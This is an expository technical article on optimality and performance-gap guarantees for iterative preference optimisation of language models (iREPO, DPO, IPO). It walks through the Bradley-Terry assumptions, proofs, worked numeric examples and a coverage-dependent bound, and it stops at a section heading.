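# Theoretical guarantees for iterative preference optimisation: optimality under ideal assumptions and performance-gap bounds

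## What is trained, and what are the two kinds of guarantee?

Iterative preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on comparisons between its own responses. A developer starts with a model that can already write fluently and follow instructions. The model generates responses to many prompts, annotators (people or other AI models) mark which responses they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make responses like the preferred ones more probable. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. Researchers who propose such a method often give two mathematical results about it. The first is a theorem that the method finds the best possible model under idealised assumptions. The second is an upper limit on how far short of that model it falls when some of those assumptions fail. Le, Shu and colleagues (2024) give both results in *iREPO* for a method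 that fits a model to the margin of the annotators' votes.

In the theory, a language model is a policy $\pi$ that assigns a probability $\pi(y|x)$ to each possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The starting model is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A round is one cycle of sampling responses, comparing them and updating the model.

### One round of training

Suppose a model generates two responses to the prompt "Why is the sky blue?" Response A explains that air scatters blue light more strongly than red. Response B explains that the sky reflects the sea. Eight of ten annotators pick A, so the update raises the probability of A relative to B. A real round does this for thousands of prompts at once, and it also shifts the probabilities of responses that nobody compared, because the same network parameters produce them all.

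*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses the simplest scheme of this kind. In each round, the algorithm draws prompts, samples two responses to each from the current policy, collects one label per pair, and fits the next policy to that batch alone. Comparisons of the current policy's own responses are called on-policy data, while offline data is collected beforehand, possibly from a different model. The training loss comes from an offline method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), and deriving it takes three steps.

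### From votes to a training loss

Start with the votes. The Bradley-Terry model is the assumption that each response has a score, or reward, $r^*(x,y)$, and that the difference of two scores fixes the probability that an annotator prefers one response to the other:

$$p^*(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,A) - r^*(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Under this model, the difference between the scores of responses A and B equals the log-odds of A being preferred, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that an annotator prefers A. If 80% of the whole annotator population prefers A, the difference is $\log 4$, about 1.39. Votes can't determine absolute scores, because adding five points to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change any of the probabilities.

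The assumption is restrictive because log-odds have to add up along a chain. If 80% of people prefer response A to B and 80% prefer B to C, then under the model 94% must prefer A to C. The model cannot fit a population in which 85% prefer A to C, or one in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Next comes the goal of training. Maximising the score alone would let the policy drift towards odd responses on which the scores are unreliable, so the usual goal is the KL-regularised objective, the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

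$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\, r^*(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over responses from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and the number $\beta$ sets its weight. This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r^*(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

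where $Z(x)$ is the sum over all responses that makes the probabilities add to one. The proof is short. Writing the reward as $\beta\log\exp(r^*/\beta)$ and moving it inside the logarithm of the penalty turns the objective, for each prompt, into $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The second is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only at $\pi=\pi^*$. As a by-product, the value that any policy loses against the best one is exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, averaged over prompts.

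Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and their scores are $\log 4$ and 0. With $\beta=1$ the weights are $0.4\times4=1.6$ and $0.6$, so the best policy produces A with probability $1.6/2.2$, or 73%. With the same annotators, this probability rises to 91% at $\beta=0.5$ and above 99.999% at $\beta=0.1$. So the "best policy" in these theorems is best only for a given $\beta$ and starting model, and it may not always answer correctly.

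The last step is the idea of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The standard approach until then, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then trains the policy against it. Rafailov and colleagues solved the closed form for the reward instead:

$$r^*(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

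The sum $Z(x)$ runs over far too many responses for anyone to compute, but it is the same for A and B, so it cancels in the score difference. What remains, $u(x,y)=\beta\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$, is the implicit reward that a policy assigns to a response. In the example with $\beta=1$ the implicit rewards of the best policy are 0.60 for A and −0.79 for B. Neither equals the true score, yet their difference is 1.39, as it should be. Putting implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss for a comparison in which $y_w$ won and $y_l$ lost:

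$$-\log\sigma\big(u(x,y_w) - u(x,y_l)\big).$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. Each comparison pulls the parameters towards its winner, with a weight equal to the current policy's implied probability that the loser would win. At the start every weight is one half, so eight votes for A outweigh two for B. Once A's implicit reward exceeds B's by 1.39, the eight votes carry weight 0.2 each and the two votes carry 0.8 each, so the pulls cancel. By then the average loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.50, the lowest possible with these votes. If the pulls cancel for every pair of responses, all the score differences are right, and the policy must be $\pi^*$.

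### The two kinds of guarantee

An optimality guarantee is a theorem that a method returns the best policy if its stated assumptions hold exactly. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) states that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the Bradley-Terry model fits the preference data perfectly and the reward used in RLHF is the true minimiser of its loss. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) has a similar theorem for what it calls exact optimisation, where there is infinite preference data and no statistical or computational error. In this setting, RLHF and DPO each reach the optimal value if the reward model and the policy model are both expressive enough.

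Such a theorem guarantees nothing when its assumptions are only approximately true, for example when the vote shares are off by one percentage point, even though the resulting policy may be excellent. A performance-gap bound can still apply in such cases. It limits how much worse the returned policy can be than the best one, in terms of quantities such as the number of comparisons, the number of annotators, and how well the sampled responses cover the ones that matter. The bound has its own assumptions, usually a subset of the ideal ones. Setting all its error terms to zero normally gives the optimality guarantee, or something close to it.

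### The same pair in reinforcement learning

This division of labour is much older than language models. Reinforcement learning studies an agent that moves between states, chooses actions and collects rewards. A reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, for some $\gamma$ below one, and the value of a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from there. Value iteration, a method from the 1950s, starts from any guess at the values and repeatedly replaces each state's value with the best achievable sum of the immediate reward and the discounted old value of the next state. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.9$, less than 0.003% of the initial error remains after a hundred passes. In the limit, the values are exact and acting on them is optimal.

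In a large problem nobody can carry out a pass exactly. Scherrer (2007), in *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration*, writes the inexact pass as the exact one plus an error $\epsilon_k$, which can stand for rounding, for a function approximator that cannot represent the values, or for sampling noise. The iteration then need not converge at all. There is still a bound, which Scherrer credits to Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's 1996 textbook:

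$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\,\max_s\big[v_*(s) - v^{\pi_k}(s)\big] \;\le\; \frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \epsilon = \sup_k\,\max_s|\epsilon_k(s)|.$$

The left side is the value lost, in the worst state and in the long run, by using the policy from pass $k$ instead of the optimal one. The right side is the largest error in any pass, times a constant. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because errors accumulate over passes as $\epsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)$. The other, with the $2\gamma$, comes from repeatedly acting on slightly wrong values.

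The constant is 180 for $\gamma=0.9$ and 19,800 for $\gamma=0.99$. In the latter case, an error of 0.01 per pass gives a bound of 198. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, so the bound is uninformative, although correct. A better proof cannot remove the problem entirely. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2012) constructs small examples in which the loss equals a slightly sharper version of the bound. Changing the algorithm to cycle through the policies of all earlier passes, instead of keeping only the last one, does remove a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ from the bound.

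Two refinements from this literature reappear in preference learning. The bound above depends on the error in the worst state, but training usually controls an average error over some distribution of states. Rémi Munos showed that the average suffices if it is multiplied by a factor for how unevenly that distribution covers the states the agent may reach. The coverage coefficient in bounds for language models developed from this factor. The second refinement comes from Azar, Gómez and Kappen (2010). *Dynamic Policy Programming* starts with a KL penalty against a baseline policy and replaces the baseline with the newly computed policy each round, much as iterative preference methods can do. The exact algorithm converges to the optimal policy, with a shortfall that shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of rounds. The bound for the approximate version depends on the average of the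 errors over rounds rather than the largest, so random errors in opposite directions can cancel.

### How to read a bound on preferences

Most theory for language models, including that of Kim and colleagues, treats a whole response as a single action. This removes the discount factor and, with it, the constant $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. The errors come largely from finite samples of people and responses, so the analysis must measure the distance between probabilities and account for chance in the sampling.

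A common measure is the total variation distance, half the summed absolute difference of two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|.$$

It lies between 0 and 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ assign to the same event. For two yes/no probabilities $p$ and $q$ it is $|p-q|$. Some authors, including Le and colleagues, omit the factor of 1/2, which doubles every figure. A bound on the distance between preferences is not automatically a bound on the distance between policies. In the sky example, the reference policy implies a preference probability of 0.5 and the population's is 0.8, so the distance between preferences is 0.3. The distance between the reference policy and the best policy, as distributions over responses, is 0.33 at $\beta=1$ and 0.60 at $\beta=0.1$, while the distance between preferences is 0.3 in both cases.

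Chance enters because an unlucky sample can mislead any method. Many bounds therefore hold "with high probability", meaning in all but a fraction $\delta$ of possible samples, where the reader may choose $\delta$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages, is a simple case. If $h$ independent annotators vote on a pair, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ their vote share differs from the population's by at most

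$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2h}}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$ this is $1.36/\sqrt{h}$, which is 0.136 with 100 annotators and 0.068 with 400. Allowing failure in only one of a thousand samples ($\delta=0.001$) raises the constant from 1.36 to 1.95. Other bounds hold "in expectation", meaning they limit the average error over all possible samples but not the error on any particular sample.

Papers usually shorten such a result to $O(1/\sqrt{h})$, which means that the error is at most $c/\sqrt{h}$ for some constant $c$ once $h$ is large enough. The notation shows that halving this bound takes four times as many annotators, but it omits the value of $c$. With a hundred annotators, a constant of 1.36 gives a bound of 0.136, while a constant of 1,000 gives a bound of 100, which is uninformative for a distance that cannot exceed 1. The constant may also depend on $\beta$, on the range of the rewards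 or on the size of the model, so a reader who wants a number has to work it out from the proof.

### Where ideal assumptions enter

There are five places to look for them, and the preference model is one. Bradley-Terry may not describe the annotators' preferences correctly, and it causes problems even when they all agree. Azar and colleagues point out in their paper on human preferences that if everyone prefers A to B, the score difference has to be infinite, and the optimal policy never produces B, however large $\beta$ is.

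Another is the model class. The derivation of the closed form allows any distribution, but a network with a fixed number of parameters can represent only some. Realizability is the assumption that some setting of the parameters fits the target exactly. Kim and colleagues assume it for a simple family of policies and note that an extra error term can replace the assumption.

More annotators per pair bring the vote share closer to the population's, and more sampled pairs bring the average loss in the batch closer to the average over everything the policy might generate. With few annotators, the votes can be unanimous even when the population is divided. Azar and colleagues give an example in which the true preference is 0.8 but the few votes collected all agree. With three annotators, all three will favour A about half the time, and the policy that best fits those votes again gives B probability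 zero.

Data coverage differs from data quantity. The loss constrains the policy only on the kinds of response that appear in the training data. If the sampling policy produces some excellent kind of answer once in a million attempts, a batch of 20,000 pairs has a 96% chance of containing no example of it, and adding annotators would not change that.

Finally, the theorems take the next policy to be the exact minimiser of the loss. In practice, a developer runs a gradient method for a limited number of steps on a network whose loss surface has no known shape. The path the optimiser takes can matter even when the solution is fixed. In the ideal case of *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, RLHF and DPO approach the same solution along different paths and at different speeds.

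## What does the optimality result assume, and what does it prove?

Preference datasets often record only the winner of each comparison, so a 6–4 vote looks the same as a 9–1 vote. Le and colleagues designed iREPO to keep this difference by fitting the policy to the log-odds of the votes. Their optimality guarantee, Lemma 4.4, describes the policy that results when the fit is perfect.

### The algorithm and its loss

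iREPO starts from the reference policy. In each round, the developer

1. draws prompts and samples two responses to each from the previous round's policy,
2. picks $m$ of the resulting pairs at random,
3. shows each pair to $h$ annotators and records the share $\mathcal{P}^h$ who prefer response $y_1$ to $y_2$,
4. chooses the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the total loss on these pairs.

After the last round, the developer keeps whichever policy did best on validation data.

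Write $z=(x,y_1,y_2)$ for a prompt with two responses, and $R_\theta(z)$ for the difference between the implicit rewards of the two responses:

$$R_\theta(z) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2|x)}.$$

The loss is the squared error between this difference and the log-odds of the vote:

$$\ell(\theta;z) = \big[R_\theta(z) - \operatorname{logit}\mathcal{P}^h(z)\big]^2.$$

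In the sky example, eight of ten annotators prefer response A, so the target is $\log 4$, or 1.39. Before training, the policy equals the reference policy, so $R_\theta$ is zero and the loss is 1.92. The loss falls to zero when $R_\theta$ reaches 1.39 and rises again if $R_\theta$ exceeds it. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), the closest method in Le and colleagues' comparison, also uses a squared error in the implicit reward difference, but its target is 1/2 for every pair, while iREPO's target is 0.41 for a 6–4 vote and 2.20 for a 9–1 vote.

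The exact minimiser of DPO's loss also matches the log-odds, as *Mind the Gap* (2026) restates. The squared loss and DPO's loss therefore lead to different policies only when the fit is inexact. The squared loss is convenient in proofs because a perfect fit has a loss of exactly zero, whereas DPO's lowest possible loss depends on how divided the annotators are.

Other papers use a loss of the same form as Le and colleagues. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) fits the same implicit reward difference to the difference between two scores from a separately trained reward model. It cites two other 2024 papers that use the same regression, one of which, on the REBEL algorithm, applies it to newly generated responses. iREPO differs in taking its targets directly from votes.

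The reference policy in the loss is the original starting model in every round, and each round minimises the loss on its own batch. Earlier rounds therefore influence a later one only by giving the optimiser a starting point and by changing the responses that the model generates.

### From two responses to several

In the first version of the paper, each training pair consists of the two responses the model generated. In a later version, the model generates several responses to each prompt and annotators compare them in pairs. Ernst Zermelo's 1929 method then converts these comparisons into a strength $w_i$ for each response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this strength is the exponential of the response's score. Training uses only the strongest response, $s$, and the weakest, $l$, with the target $\log(w_s/w_l)$.

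Zermelo's method gives every response the same strength at first and then repeats the update

$$w_i \;\leftarrow\; \frac{W_i}{\sum_{j\neq i} n_{ij}/(w_i+w_j)},$$

where $W_i$ is the number of votes that response $i$ won and $n_{ij}$ is the number of votes on the pair $i,j$. The strengths stop changing when the number of wins that the Bradley-Terry model predicts for each response equals the number it actually won.

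Suppose ten annotators prefer A to B by 8–2, B to C by 8–2, and A to C by 9–1. Starting from equal strengths, one update of Zermelo's method gives A, B and C strengths of 1.7, 1.0 and 0.3. Further updates bring the ratio to about 12 : 3.5 : 1, so the target for A against C, the log of their strength ratio, is 2.49. This uses all thirty votes and falls between the 2.20 given by the direct vote between A and C and the 2.77 given by adding the log-odds of the other two votes.

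Zermelo's method also handles unanimous votes better. A 10–0 vote has infinite log-odds, so the loss in the first version has no finite value. If the vote between A and C in the example had been 10–0, with the other two unchanged, Zermelo's method would have given a target of 3.27. It still fails if C loses every vote to both A and B. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) explains that a unique set of finite strengths exists only if no item or group of items wins every comparison against the rest.

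Both versions contain the same lemma and the same three numbered assumptions.

### What the lemma assumes

Assumption 4.1 is realizability. It requires some setting $\theta^*$ of the parameters for which the expected loss is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(\theta^*;z)\big]=0.$$

The average squared error is zero only if the error is zero on every pair that the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ can produce, so a network that is merely very accurate on average does not meet the assumption. The assumption also restricts the votes, because implicit reward differences add up along a chain and vote shares need not. With the 8–2, 8–2 and 9–1 votes above, no policy fits all three pairs in the first version of the loss, however large the network.

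Assumption 4.2 is that there are enough annotators for the vote share $\mathcal{P}^h$ to match the preference $\mathcal{P}^*$ of the whole population. This removes sampling error, but the population's own preferences may still be inconsistent, and realizability has to rule that out. If some policy fits the population's log-odds exactly, then its implicit rewards are scores whose differences determine the preference probabilities, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Le and colleagues introduce this model in the problem setup without listing it as an assumption, but Assumptions 4.1 and 4.2 together imply it for every pair that can occur in training.

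Assumption 4.3 states that in some round, $\tau^*$, the new policy is nearly the same as the previous one, so the two policies generate data with nearly the same support (the set of prompts and responses with positive probability). Le and colleagues assume that such a round exists and do not derive it from the algorithm. They write both this assumption and Assumption 4.2 with $\approx$ and no stated tolerance, then treat the quantities as equal in the proof.

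The lemma's statement contains two further idealisations. It assumes that the policy minimises the expected loss over everything the sampler might produce, whereas the algorithm has only $m$ pairs. It also assumes that the minimisation is exact, meaning that the optimiser has found the best parameters available.

### The lemma and its proof

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy from round $\tau^*$ and $\hat R$ its implicit reward difference. The lemma contains two claims. One is that $\hat\pi$ implies the same preferences as the population:

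$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y_1,y_2\sim\hat\pi}\,\big|\mathcal{P}^*(z)-\sigma(\hat R(z))\big| = 0.$$

The quantity inside the expectation is the total variation distance between the population's vote on a pair and the vote predicted from the policy's implicit rewards. The other claim is that $\hat\pi$ is an optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective with a reward $\hat r$ built from $\hat\pi$ itself.

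The proof of the matching claim is a chain of four relations, over pairs from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of round $\tau^*$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\big|\sigma(\hat R)-\mathcal{P}^*\big|
&= \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\big|\sigma(\hat R)-\sigma(\operatorname{logit}\mathcal{P}^*)\big|\\
&\le \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\big|\hat R-\operatorname{logit}\mathcal{P}^*\big|\\
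&\le \tfrac14\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat R-\operatorname{logit}\mathcal{P}^*\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}\\
&= 0.
\end{aligned}$$

The equality in the first line holds because the logistic function $\sigma$ is the inverse of the logit. The second line uses the slope of $\sigma$, which is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ and never exceeds 1/4. By the mean value theorem, two inputs that differ by $d$ therefore have outputs that differ by at most $d/4$. For example, a policy with $\hat R=1.2$ where the true log-odds are 1.39 predicts a vote share of 76.9% instead of 80%, an error of 3.1 percentage points, which is within the bound of 4.7. The third line follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which implies that the average absolute error is at most the square root of the average squared error.

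The last line uses Assumptions 4.1 and 4.2. Under Assumption 4.2, the expression in the brackets is the iREPO error, so its expected square is the expected loss. Under Assumption 4.1, some parameter setting has zero expected loss. Since $\hat\pi$ minimises the expected loss, it must also have zero expected loss.

This establishes the match on pairs from $\mathcal{D}$, which the previous round's policy generated, but the lemma is about pairs from $\hat\pi$. To connect the two, Le and colleagues use Assumption 4.3, under which the two policies are the same.

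If the loss is exactly zero, there is a shorter proof. Every pair in the support has $\hat R=\operatorname{logit}\mathcal{P}^*$, and applying $\sigma$ to both sides gives the result without any inequality. The longer chain of inequalities still works when the error is positive, and Le and colleagues use it again for their performance-gap bound, Theorem 4.5.

The shorter argument also shows that Assumption 4.3 is stronger than necessary. If the error is zero on every possible pair, it stays zero however often each pair occurs. The two policies can therefore differ greatly, as long as $\hat\pi$ produces nothing that the earlier policy could not. Language models meet this condition almost automatically, because the final layer gives every next token a positive probability. Sampling settings can break the condition, as when top-p, a common setting, discards the least probable tokens at each step.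 Le and colleagues did not use top-p in their experiments, but they stopped every response at 512 tokens, so their data contained no complete answer longer than that.

### Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward

The lemma's optimality claim sounds stronger than the matching claim, but on its own it has no content. The reward in it is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\hat\pi(y|x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big],$$

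which is the implicit reward of $\hat\pi$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Take any policy $\pi$ at all, trained or not, and use its implicit reward plus any function $c(x)$ of the prompt as the reward in the KL-regularised objective. For another policy $\pi'$, the reference policy in the reward cancels against the one in the penalty, which leaves

$$J(\pi') = \mathbb{E}_x\,c(x) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi'(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big).$$

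This is largest when $\pi'=\pi$, so every policy maximises the objective for its own implicit reward.

Suppose training on the sky question produced a bad policy that gives the correct response A a probability of 10% and the incorrect response B 90%, while the reference policy gave them 40% and 60%. With $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards are $\log(0.1/0.4)=-1.39$ for A and $\log(0.9/0.6)=0.41$ for B. The optimal policy for these rewards gives A a probability of $0.4\times0.25=0.1$ and B a probability of $0.6\times1.5=0.9$, which is the bad policy again. The untrained model is also optimal for its own implicit reward, which is zero for every response. The lemma's "optimal policy" is therefore optimal for the policy's own implicit reward, but not necessarily for the annotators' true reward.

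### How the two claims combine

The argument still needs a proof that the implicit reward equals the true reward, or is close enough to it. The matching claim provides this proof, given the right support.

If the policy's implied preferences equal the population's on every pair of responses, then under the Bradley-Terry model

$$\hat r(x,y_1)-\hat r(x,y_2) = r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)$$

for all $y_1$ and $y_2$. Fix one response $y_0$ to each prompt and use it as $y_2$ throughout. Rearranging gives $\hat r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + c(x)$, where $c(x)=\hat r(x,y_0)-r^*(x,y_0)$ does not depend on $y$. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward raises the objective by the same amount for every policy, so both rewards have the same best policy. For $\hat r$ that policy is $\hat\pi$, by the identity above. Hence $\hat\pi$ is also best for $r^*$, and the lemma becomes a real optimality guarantee.

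Rafailov and colleagues had already proved the components of this argument for DPO. They also showed that if the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, each set of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt contains exactly one that is the implicit reward of some policy. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) put it this way in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*: a policy is optimal if and only if its implicit reward equals the true reward plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

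Hong and colleagues include the equivalence mainly to argue that training may not achieve it. They show that if even one response never appears in the data, the loss has many minimisers, only one of which is the optimal policy. Their small experiment is consistent with this. They took responses written for other prompts, which annotators would almost never prefer, and measured the implicit rewards that a DPO-trained model gave them. These rewards should have been far below those of the losing responses in the dataset, but they were not substantially lower. The experiment concerns DPO, but iREPO uses the same implicit reward, and its loss doesn't constrain responses outside the data either.

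With exact labels, the data need not include every pair. If A is compared with B and B with C, adding the two differences gives the difference between A and C. The comparisons must still link all the responses together. Bong and Rinaldo note that when the comparisons split into separate groups, no amount of data can rank a response in one group against a response in another.

### Three responses and one round

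Consider a single prompt with three possible responses, whose true rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Let $\beta=1$ and let the reference policy give each response a probability of one third. The reference probabilities are equal, so the best policy is proportional to the exponentials of the rewards, $1$, $e$ and $e^2$:

| Response | True reward | Reference policy | Best policy | Implicit reward of the best policy |
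|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.09 | −1.31 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Each implicit reward is 1.31 below the true one, and 1.31 is $\log Z$ for this prompt.

Now run iREPO with exact labels, unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution. In the opening round, pairs come from the reference policy, and every pair of responses turns up. The population prefers response 2 to response 1 with probability 73%, and response 3 to response 1 with probability 88%, so the targets are log-odds of 1 and 2. A loss of zero requires

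$$\log\frac{\pi(2)}{\pi(1)} = 1, \qquad \log\frac{\pi(3)}{\pi(1)} = 2.$$

Since the probabilities must add to one, the only solution is the best policy, so the algorithm reaches it in one round. In the second round, the best policy generates the pairs and the targets are the same, so the loss is already zero and the policy doesn't change. Assumption 4.3 holds for the first time in this round, because two successive policies are equal. The lemma therefore applies only after the policy is already optimal.

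The same is true for any number of prompts and responses. The starting model supplies the first round's data, and if it can produce every response, an exact fit to all its pairs determines every difference in reward. Fisch and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their version of the loss. On a fixed dataset of sufficiently diverse responses, the exact minimiser also maximises the KL-regularised objective, without further rounds or new samples from the model. So the lemma cannot explain why iteration would help, because an algorithm that never updated its sampler would have the same guarantee.

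The lemma needs the sampler to have full support, meaning that it can produce every response, before "optimal" can refer to the true reward. Le and colleagues do not list this as an assumption. Suppose we change the example so that the sampler never produces response 3, and training returns a policy with probabilities 0.27, 0.73 and 0. This policy fits the only informative pair perfectly. It generates the same two responses as the sampler, and another round leaves it unchanged, so it satisfies all three assumptions and the matching claim holds. It is also optimal for its own implicit reward. However, its value on the true objective is 0.21, compared with 1.31 for the best policy and 1.00 for the untrained reference policy. It does worse than the reference because it has moved away from it but cannot produce the best response.

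Any benefit from a second round must come from reducing errors that the lemma assumes are zero. With limited data, for example, it matters which comparisons the annotators see. The comparison of responses 2 and 3, the two best, makes up 22% of the pairs that the reference policy generates and 33% of those from the best policy. A developer who samples from an improved policy therefore collects more votes on the choice between them and fewer on the worst response. With exact targets and unlimited samples of every pair, these proportions don't affect the answer.

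## How is the performance-gap bound proved, and which assumptions does it keep?

Theorem 4.5, the performance-gap bound for iREPO, allows two of these errors to be positive. It bounds how far a trained policy can deviate from the population's preferences, given only $m$ sampled pairs with $h$ annotators each.

### The theorem

From here on, let $\hat R(z)$ be the implicit reward difference of the policy that minimises the iREPO loss on the $m$ pairs of round $t$. Under Assumption 4.1 (realizability), Le and colleagues prove that

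$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi^*}\big|\mathcal{P}^*(z)-\sigma(\hat R(z))\big| \;\le\; \frac{c_1}{\sqrt h} + c_2\sqrt{C^{(t)}/m},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that they leave inside $O$ notation. To measure the left side, one would draw a prompt, take two responses to it from the benchmark policy $\pi^*$, and compare the population's vote on them with the vote that the trained policy implies. The first term on the right accounts for the small number of annotators and the second for the small number of pairs. The factor $C^{(t)}$ is the coverage coefficient:

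$$C^{(t)} = \sup_{\theta}\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi^*}\big[R_\theta(z)-\operatorname{logit}\mathcal{P}^h(z)\big]^2}{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}^{(t)}}\big[R_\theta(z)-\operatorname{logit}\mathcal{P}^h(z)\big]^2}.$$

The numerator is the average squared error on pairs from the benchmark policy. The denominator is the same error on pairs from $\mathcal{D}^{(t)}$, the distribution that the training data comes from. The supremum gives the worst-case ratio over the parameters.

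Le and colleagues work with twice the standard total variation, which doubles their left side and the constants in their proof.

### The proof

Start with one pair $z$ and place the panel's vote share $\mathcal{P}^h$ between the population's preference and the policy's prediction. By the triangle inequality,

$$\big|\mathcal{P}^*-\sigma(\hat R)\big| \;\le\; \big|\mathcal{P}^*-\mathcal{P}^h\big| + \big|\mathcal{P}^h-\sigma(\hat R)\big|.$$

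The first part is the panel's error and the second is the policy's error in copying the panel.

The vote share from a panel of $h$ independent annotators has variance $\mathcal{P}^*(1-\mathcal{P}^*)/h$, which is at most $1/(4h)$. The average absolute error is at most the square root of the variance, so it is at most $1/(2\sqrt h)$. The same bound holds after averaging over pairs.

At this step, Le and colleagues use a uniform law of large numbers to claim a stronger result, that the error is $O(1/\sqrt h)$ for every pair at once. This is false if each pair gets its own independent votes and there are many pairs. For example, when the population is evenly divided, ten annotators all agree on about one pair in 512, and the error on that pair is 0.5. The theorem only concerns an average over pairs, so the weaker statement is enough.

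**The policy's error.** The slope of $\sigma$ and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality enter as they did in the lemma:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big|\mathcal{P}^h-\sigma(\hat R)\big| \le \tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big|\hat R-\operatorname{logit}\mathcal{P}^h\big| \le \tfrac14\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\hat R-\operatorname{logit}\mathcal{P}^h\big]^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

Training controls the squared error on pairs from $\mathcal{D}^{(t)}$, whereas the last expression concerns pairs from $\pi^*$. By the definition of $C^{(t)}$, the error on pairs from $\pi^*$ is at most $C^{(t)}$ times the error on pairs from $\mathcal{D}^{(t)}$, whatever parameters training returns. Poor coverage affects this change of distribution only by making $C^{(t)}$ larger.

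**The least-squares rate.** It remains to show that the expected squared error on $\mathcal{D}^{(t)}$ is $O(1/m)$. Le and colleagues take this from Tong Zhang's 2023 textbook, *Mathematical Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms*. The slides for its third chapter, *Uniform Convergence*, contain a simple version of the argument that fits the case of a perfect fit. Suppose there are $N$ candidate parameter settings and no error in log-odds ever exceeds $M$. Let $L$ be the expected squared error of the setting that training returns. Some setting fits perfectly, so the minimiser has a training loss of zero. With probability at least $1-\delta$, chance can hide an expected error of at most

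$$L \le M\sqrt{\frac{2L\ln(N/\delta)}{m}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L\le \frac{2M^2\ln(N/\delta)}{m}.$$

The expected error $L$ appears under the square root because a squared error that is nearly always close to zero also varies little from sample to sample. Without this effect, the rate would be $1/\sqrt m$ instead of $1/m$.

Putting the parts together gives a version of the theorem with its constants:

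$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi^*}\big|\mathcal{P}^*-\sigma(\hat R)\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\sqrt h} + \frac{M}{4}\sqrt{\frac{2\,C^{(t)}\ln(N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The first term is an average over random panels, and the second holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the sampled pairs. A neural network has infinitely many settings, so the bound needs another measure of flexibility in place of $\ln N$. For a model with $d$ real parameters, the argument in *Uniform Convergence* gives a squared error of order $d\ln m/m$. The $O$ in Theorem 4.5 therefore hides a dependence on the size of the network as well as on $M$.

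### What the coverage coefficient measures

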